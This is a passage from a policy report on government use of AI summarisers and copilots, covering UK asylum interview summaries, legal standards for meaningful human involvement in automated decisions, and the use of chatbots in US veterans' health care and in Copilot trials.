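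Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to verify AI outputs against the source. That is compatible with the minister's answer, because an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. Whether she reads it thoroughly depends on her working conditions, which the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined before the ACS rollout. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that 84% of the decision makers surveyed thought senior managers prioritised quantity, and only 26% said they regularly met their targets. Staff typically left after about 11 months. By the inspectors' count, 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. (The Home Office's own count was 62%.)

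In the first figures from live use, AI summaries failed checks more often than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), drawing on freedom of information responses, reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that specialists have checked 203 summaries since the rollout. They passed 139 and failed 45, and the other 19 have no reported result. They then rechecked 56 that had failed or been flagged, and failed 30. Depending on which count is right, between 15% and 24% of the checked summaries were unacceptable, compared with 9% in the pilot.

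The two rates come from different tests, which makes the live result look more serious. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the current marking form, a summary fails if specialists find it of no use for getting oriented in the case or score it two or below for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score there does not fail it. A specialist might still call a summary with a large gap useless, but the form does not require this.

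Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, estimates that 0.3% of summaries were checked between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed the total number of summaries, so Illingworth reaches the same figure by assuming one for each of about 70,000 cases. Even if the total was half that, a 15% failure rate would mean more than 5,000 unacceptable summaries in four months. The error inbox received seven reports in four months, so caseworkers either rarely notice bad summaries or rarely report them.

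No independent audit is planned because, the Home Office says, the tools are still at an early stage. Tuckett's inspection found that the reliability of APS varied, but the inspection ended before most officials had ACS. Neither tool has an entry under the transparency standard that GOV.UK Chat followed, though the Home Office says it is completing its records retrospectively. In June 2026, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold details of how it had evaluated the pilots. The Home Office plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian article.

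The Home Office's use of AI summaries may face a legal challenge. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion the group commissioned from lawyers, argues that the Home Office risks breaching its duty to examine claims rigorously when applicants may face torture. It also cites a public-law duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions. The lawyers relied on public information and were advising one side, so a court may disagree. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports the lawyers' view that applicants could use the findings to contest decisions.

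### Reading the transcript removes the saving

Suppose an applicant says on page 31 that the police visited his brother after he fled and asked where he was. The summary covers his arrest and his journey but leaves out the visit. The official then refuses the claim because she sees nothing to suggest that the authorities are still looking for him. Every sentence in the summary is true, so she can discover the omission only by reading page 31.

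Doctors face the same problem with omissions in clinical notes, but a doctor signs the note soon after the visit. An asylum official may return to a case long after the interview, when a summary is most useful but she is least able to check it from memory. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of decision makers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. When a different official decides the claim, that official may have no memory of the interview at all.

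An official who knows the outline of a story can probably read the transcript faster without skipping anything, so Illingworth slightly overstates the case in arguing that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. But an official who reads as slowly as before in order to check the summary saves no time. The Home Office did not record which pages officials read, so the 23-minute saving could reflect easier reading, skipped pages or both.

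The time saved is also modest compared with the harm errors can do. If 15% of summaries are unacceptable, officials save about two and a half hours for every bad summary they receive. Many of those summaries will not change the outcome, but a wrongful refusal can leave the government paying for a tribunal hearing and months of accommodation, and can send the applicant back to danger.

### How officials treat algorithmic advice

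Experiments with officials have mostly tested scores and recommendations, not summaries. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it, and made a hypothetical decision about the teachers' jobs. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

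In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. The second, with 904 participants, found the same and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither selective adherence nor a greater tendency to follow the algorithm than the expert.

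The result for civil servants is encouraging, but the experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants unusually alert to bias. If so, the effect may fade. Their test for automation bias is also narrower than the usual definition, because someone who accepts bad advice equally readily from a person and a machine would not count as biased.

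In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. One AI was programmed to be fair, and the other discriminated. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

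These effect sizes cannot be applied to asylum summaries because the tasks, professions and kind of output differ. The Dutch result is the less reassuring of the two for ACS because its participants had the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas an official relying on a summary may never see the sentence that contradicts it. The Joint Research Centre's finding is more relevant because ACS might omit more from interviews in one language than in another, which no single caseworker could detect.

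Selective adherence could also affect which summaries officials check against the transcript. An official who already doubts applicants from a certain country might accept a thin summary of their claims but open the transcript when a summary seems too favourable. Researchers could test this by giving officials mock cases with deliberate omissions in the summaries, varying the applicant's nationality and recording which pages the officials open.

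### Four ways to check a summary

**Links to the transcript** would be the cheapest improvement. If each sentence of the summary linked to the passage behind it, an official could check a date or a name in seconds and would catch many inventions and distortions. Links that lead only to what the summary already covers would not reveal omissions, so the software could also shade every part of the transcript that no sentence cites. The official could then concentrate on the shaded passages, which would include the police visit on page 31. She would save less time, and she could still miss a fact on a page that the summary cites for something else.

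A second summary, written without access to the first, would reveal omissions wherever the two differ. Suppose the first summary omits an important fact in 10% of cases. If the second model's omissions are independent and it also misses the fact in 10% of those cases, both summaries omit it in only 1% of all cases. If the models tend to omit the same facts and the second misses it in half of those cases, the figure is 5%. Two runs of GPT-4o would be the weakest check. A human could write a more independent summary, but would have to read the whole transcript.

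Reading a random sample of transcripts in full would show how often summaries fail. The assessor should list the important facts from each transcript before opening its summary, and fail the summary if any are missing. Measuring a failure rate of about 15% to within three percentage points takes roughly 540 transcripts, or 650 hours at 72 minutes each. The Home Office would need a sample of that size for every language or nationality it wanted to measure as precisely.

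The Home Office could also use sampling to test whether summaries make decisions worse, which the pilots left open. It could withhold summaries from a random half of cases and have assessors grade the decisions without knowing which half they came from. Detecting a fall from 54% satisfactory to 49% would take about 1,600 decisions in each group. The total, about 3,200, is close to the 3,040 decisions sampled in the inspectors' data for a single year, so the test would add little extra work.

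**Showing the summary to the applicant** involves the person most likely to notice what is missing. An applicant who saw the summary could ask the official to read page 31 before deciding. Applicants can already correct their interview record, according to Illingworth, but they cannot see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, has confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell them about the use of AI.

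Showing applicants the summary would take time, and some would use the opportunity to add new claims. The Home Office could limit corrections to passages already in the transcript and show the summary only when an official intends to refuse asylum. Many applicants would need a translation, and those without a lawyer might not realise which omission matters. For them, the official's own reading of the transcript would remain the main protection.

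## What the law counts as human involvement

The Home Office defends its asylum tools by saying that an official decides every claim. This matters legally because several laws treat a decision differently once a person has taken part in it, though they differ on how much the person has to do. The American state laws on insurance denials require a reviewer for one kind of output, while California's rule on patient messages waives a disclaimer if a licensed provider has reviewed the message. Five broader rules, from the EU, the UK, Canada and the United States, cover many kinds of decision.

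A hypothetical case helps to compare them. A woman applies for a benefit for people whose illness limits their work. A copilot reads her form and 30 pages of medical reports, then drafts a refusal with reasons. An official confirms it two minutes later. At 250 words a minute, he could read about 500 words in that time, which would cover the draft letter but almost none of the evidence.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

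The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to health data. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

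Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if an office merely adds an official who clicks "confirm". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The official in the example probably has the authority, but he has not considered the medical reports.

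The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reached a similar result in a different way in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

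The court considered whether the score itself could be the decision and found that three conditions were met. The concept of a "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also affected people significantly since, as the German court had found, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

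The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything. The lender might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

By analogy, if officials confirm nearly every refusal the copilot drafts, the draft could count as the decision, with the official's two-minute review coming after it. The ruling does not depend on whether the lender was right to follow the score, so a good record of accuracy would not obviously help the benefits office. But the analogy has limits. The court's concern about a gap arose from a three-party arrangement, whereas a claimant can directly ask an office that runs its own copilot for an explanation. The copilot also produces a draft letter, while the score in the ruling was a probability. The parallel would be closer if an outside company sent the office a score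 for each claimant's fitness to work. The court did not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score before it counts as a decision.

Article 22 may change. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that objects to the change, the European Commission has proposed that the article no longer take the form of a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists several amendments to the GDPR in that position, but none to Article 22. The Council still has to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament.

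### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations can now make most such decisions if they provide safeguards. Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, are still prohibited, with exceptions.

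The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's information regulator, distinguishes human *involvement* from human *intervention*. Involvement takes place while the decision is being made and determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Intervention is a review that a person can request after an automated decision.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what meaningful involvement should include:

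- The person reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome.
- They are able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it.
- They have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- They take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as involvement. The organisation should record what the reviewer did.

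The list sets no minimum time, but the last criterion implies one. In one of the ICO's examples, a human resources manager reviews a few clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness. Two minutes might well be enough for that, but it is not enough to review 30 pages of medical evidence, so the ICO would probably regard the benefit refusal as solely automated.

Because the copilot used health data, the benefits office would then need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision. It might satisfy the second option, since the Social Security Act 1998 already lets computers make benefit decisions. It would still have to tell the claimant about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO gives organisations one month to act on such a request, or three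 if it is complex.

Constant agreement with the AI is one sign that the official's review was empty. In 2019 the ICO said that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The second condition is needed because even a careful reviewer would nearly always agree with a tool that was nearly always right. Records of when reviewers opened each case, which pages they viewed and whether they caught planted errors would help to distinguish careful reviews from empty ones.

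The British test is not settled. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says a statutory code of practice will follow. The Act also lets a minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so a future government could declare that a quick confirmation counts.

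The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision made with the confirm button would therefore not count as entirely automated, even if the official pressed it without reading anything.

Practice seems to lag behind the guidance. The ICO's draft impact assessment, published in May 2026, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In recruitment, the regulator concluded that more safeguards need to apply than employers appear to have, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but since 2022 it has generally preferred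 to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them.

### Oversight by design in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR and its British successor apply to decisions, while the EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and those who build and use them. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, who develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

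Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name. But awareness is a modest remedy. It does not extend the two minutes an official has, and in the first Lahore trial, even trained physicians made worse diagnoses when the advice was flawed.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A claimant's lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time to read the file, though the Act does not say so. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to check every output, so an office might comply with a human on the loop, who monitors refusals and can step in. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as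 matching faces in a crowd.

The office could also argue that its copilot is not high-risk because drafting a letter is a preparatory task, but this argument would probably fail. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment, but not systems that profile people. A copilot that evaluates a claimant's health and ability to work from her personal data is probably profiling her.

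None of these high-risk duties applies to the refusal yet. The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, on 29 June 2026, and it took effect in July. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Once the duties apply, breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

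### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide alone. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a score and one of four levels. The levels range from I, where the effects on people are minor and brief, to IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

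Levels I and II allow decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process must include defined points at which people intervene, and a human must make the final decision.

The score therefore determines whether the benefits office needs the official. The questionnaire scores a system's risks separately from the department's efforts to reduce them. Level II covers scores from 26% to 50% of the maximum risk, and level III covers 51% to 75%. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. This deduction moves a system that scores 55% from level III to level II, where the department no longer needs a human to decide.

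If the copilot is at level II, the two-minute confirmation is more than the directive requires. If it is at level III, the official formally meets the requirement for a human decision, but the department would have trouble showing that its intervention points have any effect. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has some influence over which rules apply. The directive requires it to publish the answers, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

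The directive is more generous than Article 22 in one respect, because a refused claimant should get a meaningful explanation of how and why the department made the decision, even at level II and even when an official took part. But the directive is government policy, not a statute. The Treasury Board, which manages the federal administration, can discipline departments that ignore it, while the claimant would normally have to use the benefit's own appeal process or ask a court to review the decision.

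### High-impact uses in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines a use of AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The use of AI in decisions on important federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact. Like the test in SCHUFA, this one depends on how much weight the output carries, so an official's signature alone does not exempt a copilot.

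Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not specify how long a review should take or require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Its 2024 predecessor directed agencies to notify people when AI had influenced a decision against them, but the 2025 list of required practices omits this duty.

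Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices. An agency that has not adopted them is supposed to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, so enforcement stays inside the government. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, but states run many American benefits, including unemployment insurance and food assistance. A claimant refused by a state office would have to rely on the programme's rules, state law and the constitutional right to due process.

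| Rule | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | Who owes the duty | What the claimant can demand | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant, solely automated decision | Consider the data and change the outcome | The deciding body, or whoever produces a score it strongly relies on | Information on the logic; usually human intervention and a challenge | Data protection authorities and courts |
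| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Assess the relevant data and alter the outcome | The deciding body | Information, a response, human intervention and a challenge | ICO and courts |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk system | Understand, override and stop the system | Provider and deployer | Notice, and an explanation under Article 86 | Market surveillance authorities |
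| Canada's directive | A federal system that makes or assists decisions | Decide, at levels III and IV | The department | An explanation and information about appeals | Treasury Board |
| US M-25-21 | An output that is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | Oversee and intervene, in a way suited to the use | The agency | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | The agency itself and OMB |

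The two-minute refusal would be treated differently under almost every row of the table. It probably fails the European and British tests for human involvement, so the rules on automated decisions would apply. Under the AI Act, it would be weak evidence of oversight but not clearly illegal. In Canada, the official's involvement might not be required at all. In the United States, the agency could cite the official as part of its oversight, and the memorandum would not require it to find out whether he catches mistakes.

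### When a human decider removes the right to an explanation

Human involvement in a decision can leave the person it affects with fewer rights. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes this paradox in medicine. Article 22 protects patients against solely automated decisions, but a clinician normally makes the final decision, so oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

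The benefit claimant is in the same position. If a computer alone refuses her claim, the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If an official takes a real part in the decision, she may lose that entitlement. The GDPR grants this information "at least" for automated decisions, so she could argue that it is also owed when an official takes part, but the text doesn't guarantee it. The British safeguards likewise apply only to solely automated decisions.

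This makes sense if the official has read the file and can give his own reasons. It does not work if he has adopted the copilot's reasons, because he would explain the refusal by repeating the draft and could not say why the model gave one medical report more weight than another. Ankolekar makes a similar point about clinicians who defer to an algorithm and then explain its conclusion as if it were their own assessment.

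The claimant's loss can be substantial. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which of his data the credit-check company had used, and how. Giving him the algorithm would not be enough, but telling him how far a change in his data would have altered the result could be appropriate. The credit-check company could not refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It would have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

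For the benefit claimant, that might mean learning that a more recent letter from her doctor would have changed the outcome. The office could check this by rerunning her case several times with the letter added, since a language model's answers vary between runs. She would learn much less from an ordinary refusal letter with the phrase "does not meet the criteria".

To claim the explanation, she also has to argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful, but the office holds the evidence, such as how long he had the file open and how often he rejects a draft. She may not even know that a copilot wrote the letter. Asylum seekers in the UK, for example, are not specifically told about the AI summaries of their interviews. The ICO's advice to record each reviewer's involvement would help a regulator, but it does not give the claimant access to those records.

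Some rules avoid the paradox. The SCHUFA ruling does so where the score itself counts as the decision, although it does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if the decision is not solely automated. Canada's directive also requires an explanation when an official takes part.

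Ordinary administrative law fills some of the remaining gap, since people refused a benefit can usually ask for reasons and appeal. But an office can give reasons for a refusal without revealing that software wrote them. The simplest fix would be to base the right to an explanation on whether AI materially influenced the decision, regardless of how many people signed it. Offices would then have to explain more decisions and keep the records needed to do so. A benefits office that saves most of an official's time on each case can probably spare the time for this.

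### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

The legal tests described so far are based on the assumption that a properly empowered reviewer makes a decision safer. The researcher Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, requiring that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and requiring human input to be "meaningful".

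Green's first objection is that studies suggest judges, officials and laypeople often cannot do what these policies expect. People defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and sometimes introduce their own biases when they use their discretion. The experiments on public officials described earlier had more mixed results, but they don't show reliable oversight either. Explanations and training have not solved the problem, so requiring involvement to be "meaningful" mostly restates the goal.

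His second objection is political. If people cannot oversee a tool, requiring oversight makes it look safe without making it safe. Agencies can then adopt software they could not defend if it made decisions automatically, and vendors can answer criticism by saying that a human decides. When something goes wrong, the official at the end of the process takes the blame, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone.

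So Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would then have to publish its case and win approval through a democratic process. An agency could not rely on officials as a safeguard unless it showed that they catch the tool's mistakes.

The benefits office could run such a test on 500 old claims with well-established outcomes. It would include 100 wrong refusals among the draft decisions and divide the drafts among officials, who would have two minutes for each. With 100 wrong refusals, the office could estimate the miss rate to within about ten percentage points. The reviewing would take 17 hours. Repeating the test at ten minutes a draft would take another 83 hours and show how the extra time changes the miss rate. Preparing reliable answers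 for the 500 claims would take longer than either round of reviewing.

One reply to Green is that officials also make mistakes without software. If an office must abandon a tool because it can't prove that oversight works, claimants may go back to a slower process with more wrong refusals. That risk is a good reason to compare officials using the tool with officials working alone. But it does little to justify skipping the test, since the office would need the same comparison to show that the tool is an improvement.

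Others, including Gaube and colleagues, think oversight can be made to work. They distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which people and AI together do better than either alone. A reviewer who doesn't achieve synergy may still be able to take over when the system fails. They also treat oversight as one layer of protection, which needs suitable staff, software and organisation. They partly agree with Green. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, and they judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, which is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce in advance.

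A human decision-maker also does more than detect errors. A claimant may want someone who can hear that her condition has worsened since the last report, use discretion in an unusual case, and answer for a refusal. Those are good reasons to keep people in benefit decisions even if they are mediocre at checking drafts. But they are much stronger reasons for a review at which the claimant can speak than for a two-minute confirmation in her absence. The ICO's human intervention comes closer to such a review because the reviewer must consider the new evidence she provides, but she has to know about it and request it.

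Green's remedy could become a formality too. A department can complete an impact assessment as carelessly as an official can confirm a draft, and on Canada's questionnaire a few points can change the obligations. Officials who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they will later, when they have a backlog. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece on US agencies, argues that somebody must also have the power to suspend a system after it goes live. To use that power well, they would need results from repeated tests on live cases, and the office would have to decide in advance the miss rate at which they would switch the copilot off.

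## General-purpose assistants in government offices

Officials can paste a complaint, a contract or a patient's record into a general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, ask for a summary or a letter, and copy the answer into any document. The official is in the loop because nothing happens until they use the text. But the same person writes the request, judges the result and sends it, and nobody else has to review it unless the organisation adds that step. The organisation may not know which of its letters and reports a chatbot helped to write.

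### Clinical notes from a chat window

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, lets staff use two general-purpose AI assistants with patient information: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information with a prompt and can copy the result into the patient's record.

In January 2026, VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, warned of a risk to patients. Its memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Two teams ran the AI work through an informal collaboration and did not coordinate with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chatbots.

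VA replied that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that its staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). This does not answer the complaint, because a clinician who makes every decision can still rely on a summary that leaves out an allergy. Baltimore television station WMAR-2 News asked VA's Maryland health system whether clinicians must verify AI-generated content before using it, but got no answer (*As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns*, 2026). Cheryl Mason, the inspector general, told the station that each professional is "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report problems.

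The VA Office of Inspector General published its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. VA could not measure how often clinicians used the chatbots for patient care, so inspectors looked at an app in which staff shared prompts. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. More than 50,000 VA staff use commercial AI products, including Copilot Chat, according to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026), so the shared prompts are probably a small sample of those staff enter.

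VA does not centrally evaluate these prompts or what they produce. The inspectors cite research by Elham Asgari and colleagues, who found invented content in 1.5% of the sentences a model wrote for clinical notes. They rated 44% of those inventions, or about 0.7% of all sentences, as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If major errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have an 18% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower the share of notes affected, and VA's own rate is unknown. They also found that a prompt's wording affects how many errors the model makes, so a badly worded prompt in a shared library could cause the same error in hundreds of notes.

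VA treats its ambient scribe as a high-impact use under White House memorandum M-25-21 and applies safeguards to it, including testing before use, monitoring and additional human oversight. It did not classify the chatbots as high-impact, so a clinician who pastes a visit transcript into VA GPT gets a note similar to the scribe's without those safeguards.

VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chatbots write new text rather than find links. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which here means the clinician. VA is right that nobody can test every use of an open-ended tool in advance, but 73 of the 79 clinical prompts were for notes or summaries, so testing those two uses would have covered most of the sample.

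### No mention of AI in 180,000 reports a year

VA staff submit about 180,000 reports a year to a system that records medical errors and near misses. The inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

This result is weak evidence about safety. A report mentions AI only if someone notices the error, finds out that a chatbot wrote the passage and thinks to record it. If staff noticed and reported a third of the errors, could trace half of those to a chatbot, and mentioned the chatbot in a tenth of the traced cases, only one error in 60 would appear in the search. At VA, tracing an error is especially hard because nothing in a patient's record marks text as AI-generated. The reporting form also had no option to list AI as a cause. The patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025, but the military health agency that shares the system had made no formal decision. Someone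 reporting a dangerous prescription might file it as a medication error without learning that the doctor had relied on a faulty AI summary.

After the January memorandum, VA gave the centre a seat on an AI assessment committee and began adding an AI category to the reporting system. It accepted the report's three recommendations, one of them only "in principle". It plans to issue guidance by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning, covering clinical uses, testing, monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. The inspectors did not ask VA to suspend the chatbots in the meantime.

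### How the inspectors check their own Copilot output

The inspectors use Copilot Chat too, including for audits of healthcare facilities (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). The VA Office of Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) also mentions tools that transcribe and summarise interviews.

According to an appendix to the June report, the VA Office of Inspector General's team used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and observations. The team used standard prompts that had been peer-reviewed and evaluated. The inspectors then confirmed that the output was faithful to the source material, edited the report and took full responsibility for it. The report cites original sources and names the four members of the inspection team.

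VA's clinicians have no procedure comparable to the inspectors' practice of tracing statements back to a transcript. But that check does little to reveal omissions, as with the asylum summaries. The inspectors do not report how many errors it caught or whether someone also read every transcript in full.

The office does not consider its use high-impact, because AI is not the principal basis for its decisions. VA defends its clinicians' use of chatbots on similar grounds. The inspectors' claim is more credible because they have published the steps behind it.

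### What the Copilot trials measured

Government trials of Copilot have mostly reported time savings. The UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. These estimates do not show whether the users checked the output properly.

The UK's Department for Business and Trade also looked at quality in its pilot of 1,000 licences. In a small set of observed tasks, staff with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than staff without it. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate. They made slides faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. In a survey, 22% of respondents said they had noticed Copilot inventing information and 43% said they had not, though some of the 43% may have been given invented information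 and believed it.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a Copilot trial with about 7,600 staff in the first half of 2024 and found that verifying and editing the output cancelled some of the time saved. Careful checking would be expected to have this effect. A test with planted errors, like the one Biro and colleagues gave physicians, would show how carefully staff check the output.

### Fewer staff to check more drafts

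The US Department of Health and Human Services reported 65% more uses of AI in 2025 than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. More than half were still pilots or not yet in use, so everyday use may have grown by less than 65%.

Over the same year, the department restructured its bureaus and moved to dismiss thousands of employees. Its Office for Civil Rights listed pilots of ChatGPT and Outlook Copilot as answers to "staffing shortages", but the inventory does not explain how either tool makes up for missing staff. The office uses ChatGPT to explain legal concepts in plain language and look for patterns in court rulings that affect Medicaid services, and Copilot to speed up correspondence with the public.

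Suppose ten investigators send 100 letters a week and a colleague spends 15 minutes checking each one. The checks take 25 hours a week, or two and a half hours per person. If four investigators leave and the other six use Copilot to write the same 100 letters, the checks still take 25 hours, but each person's share rises to more than four. The time saved on drafting could cover the extra checking, but if the office has already used that saving to justify keeping only six people, it will probably stop having a colleague check the letters.

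When experienced staff leave, an office also loses knowledge that could help it catch ChatGPT's errors. An investigator who has followed Medicaid rulings for twenty years might notice that ChatGPT has misread one, but a new colleague who asks ChatGPT to explain the ruling has little knowledge to check the answer against.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, is piloting OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. An internal study found that 94% of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports, most within 30 minutes. Someone still has to check the reports to find the other 6%. Spending five minutes on each source in a report that cites 40 would take over three hours, several times as long as most reports take to produce. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop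 that the department's plans do not make clear whether it did much groundwork for such rapid growth.

### Invented references in an Australian government report

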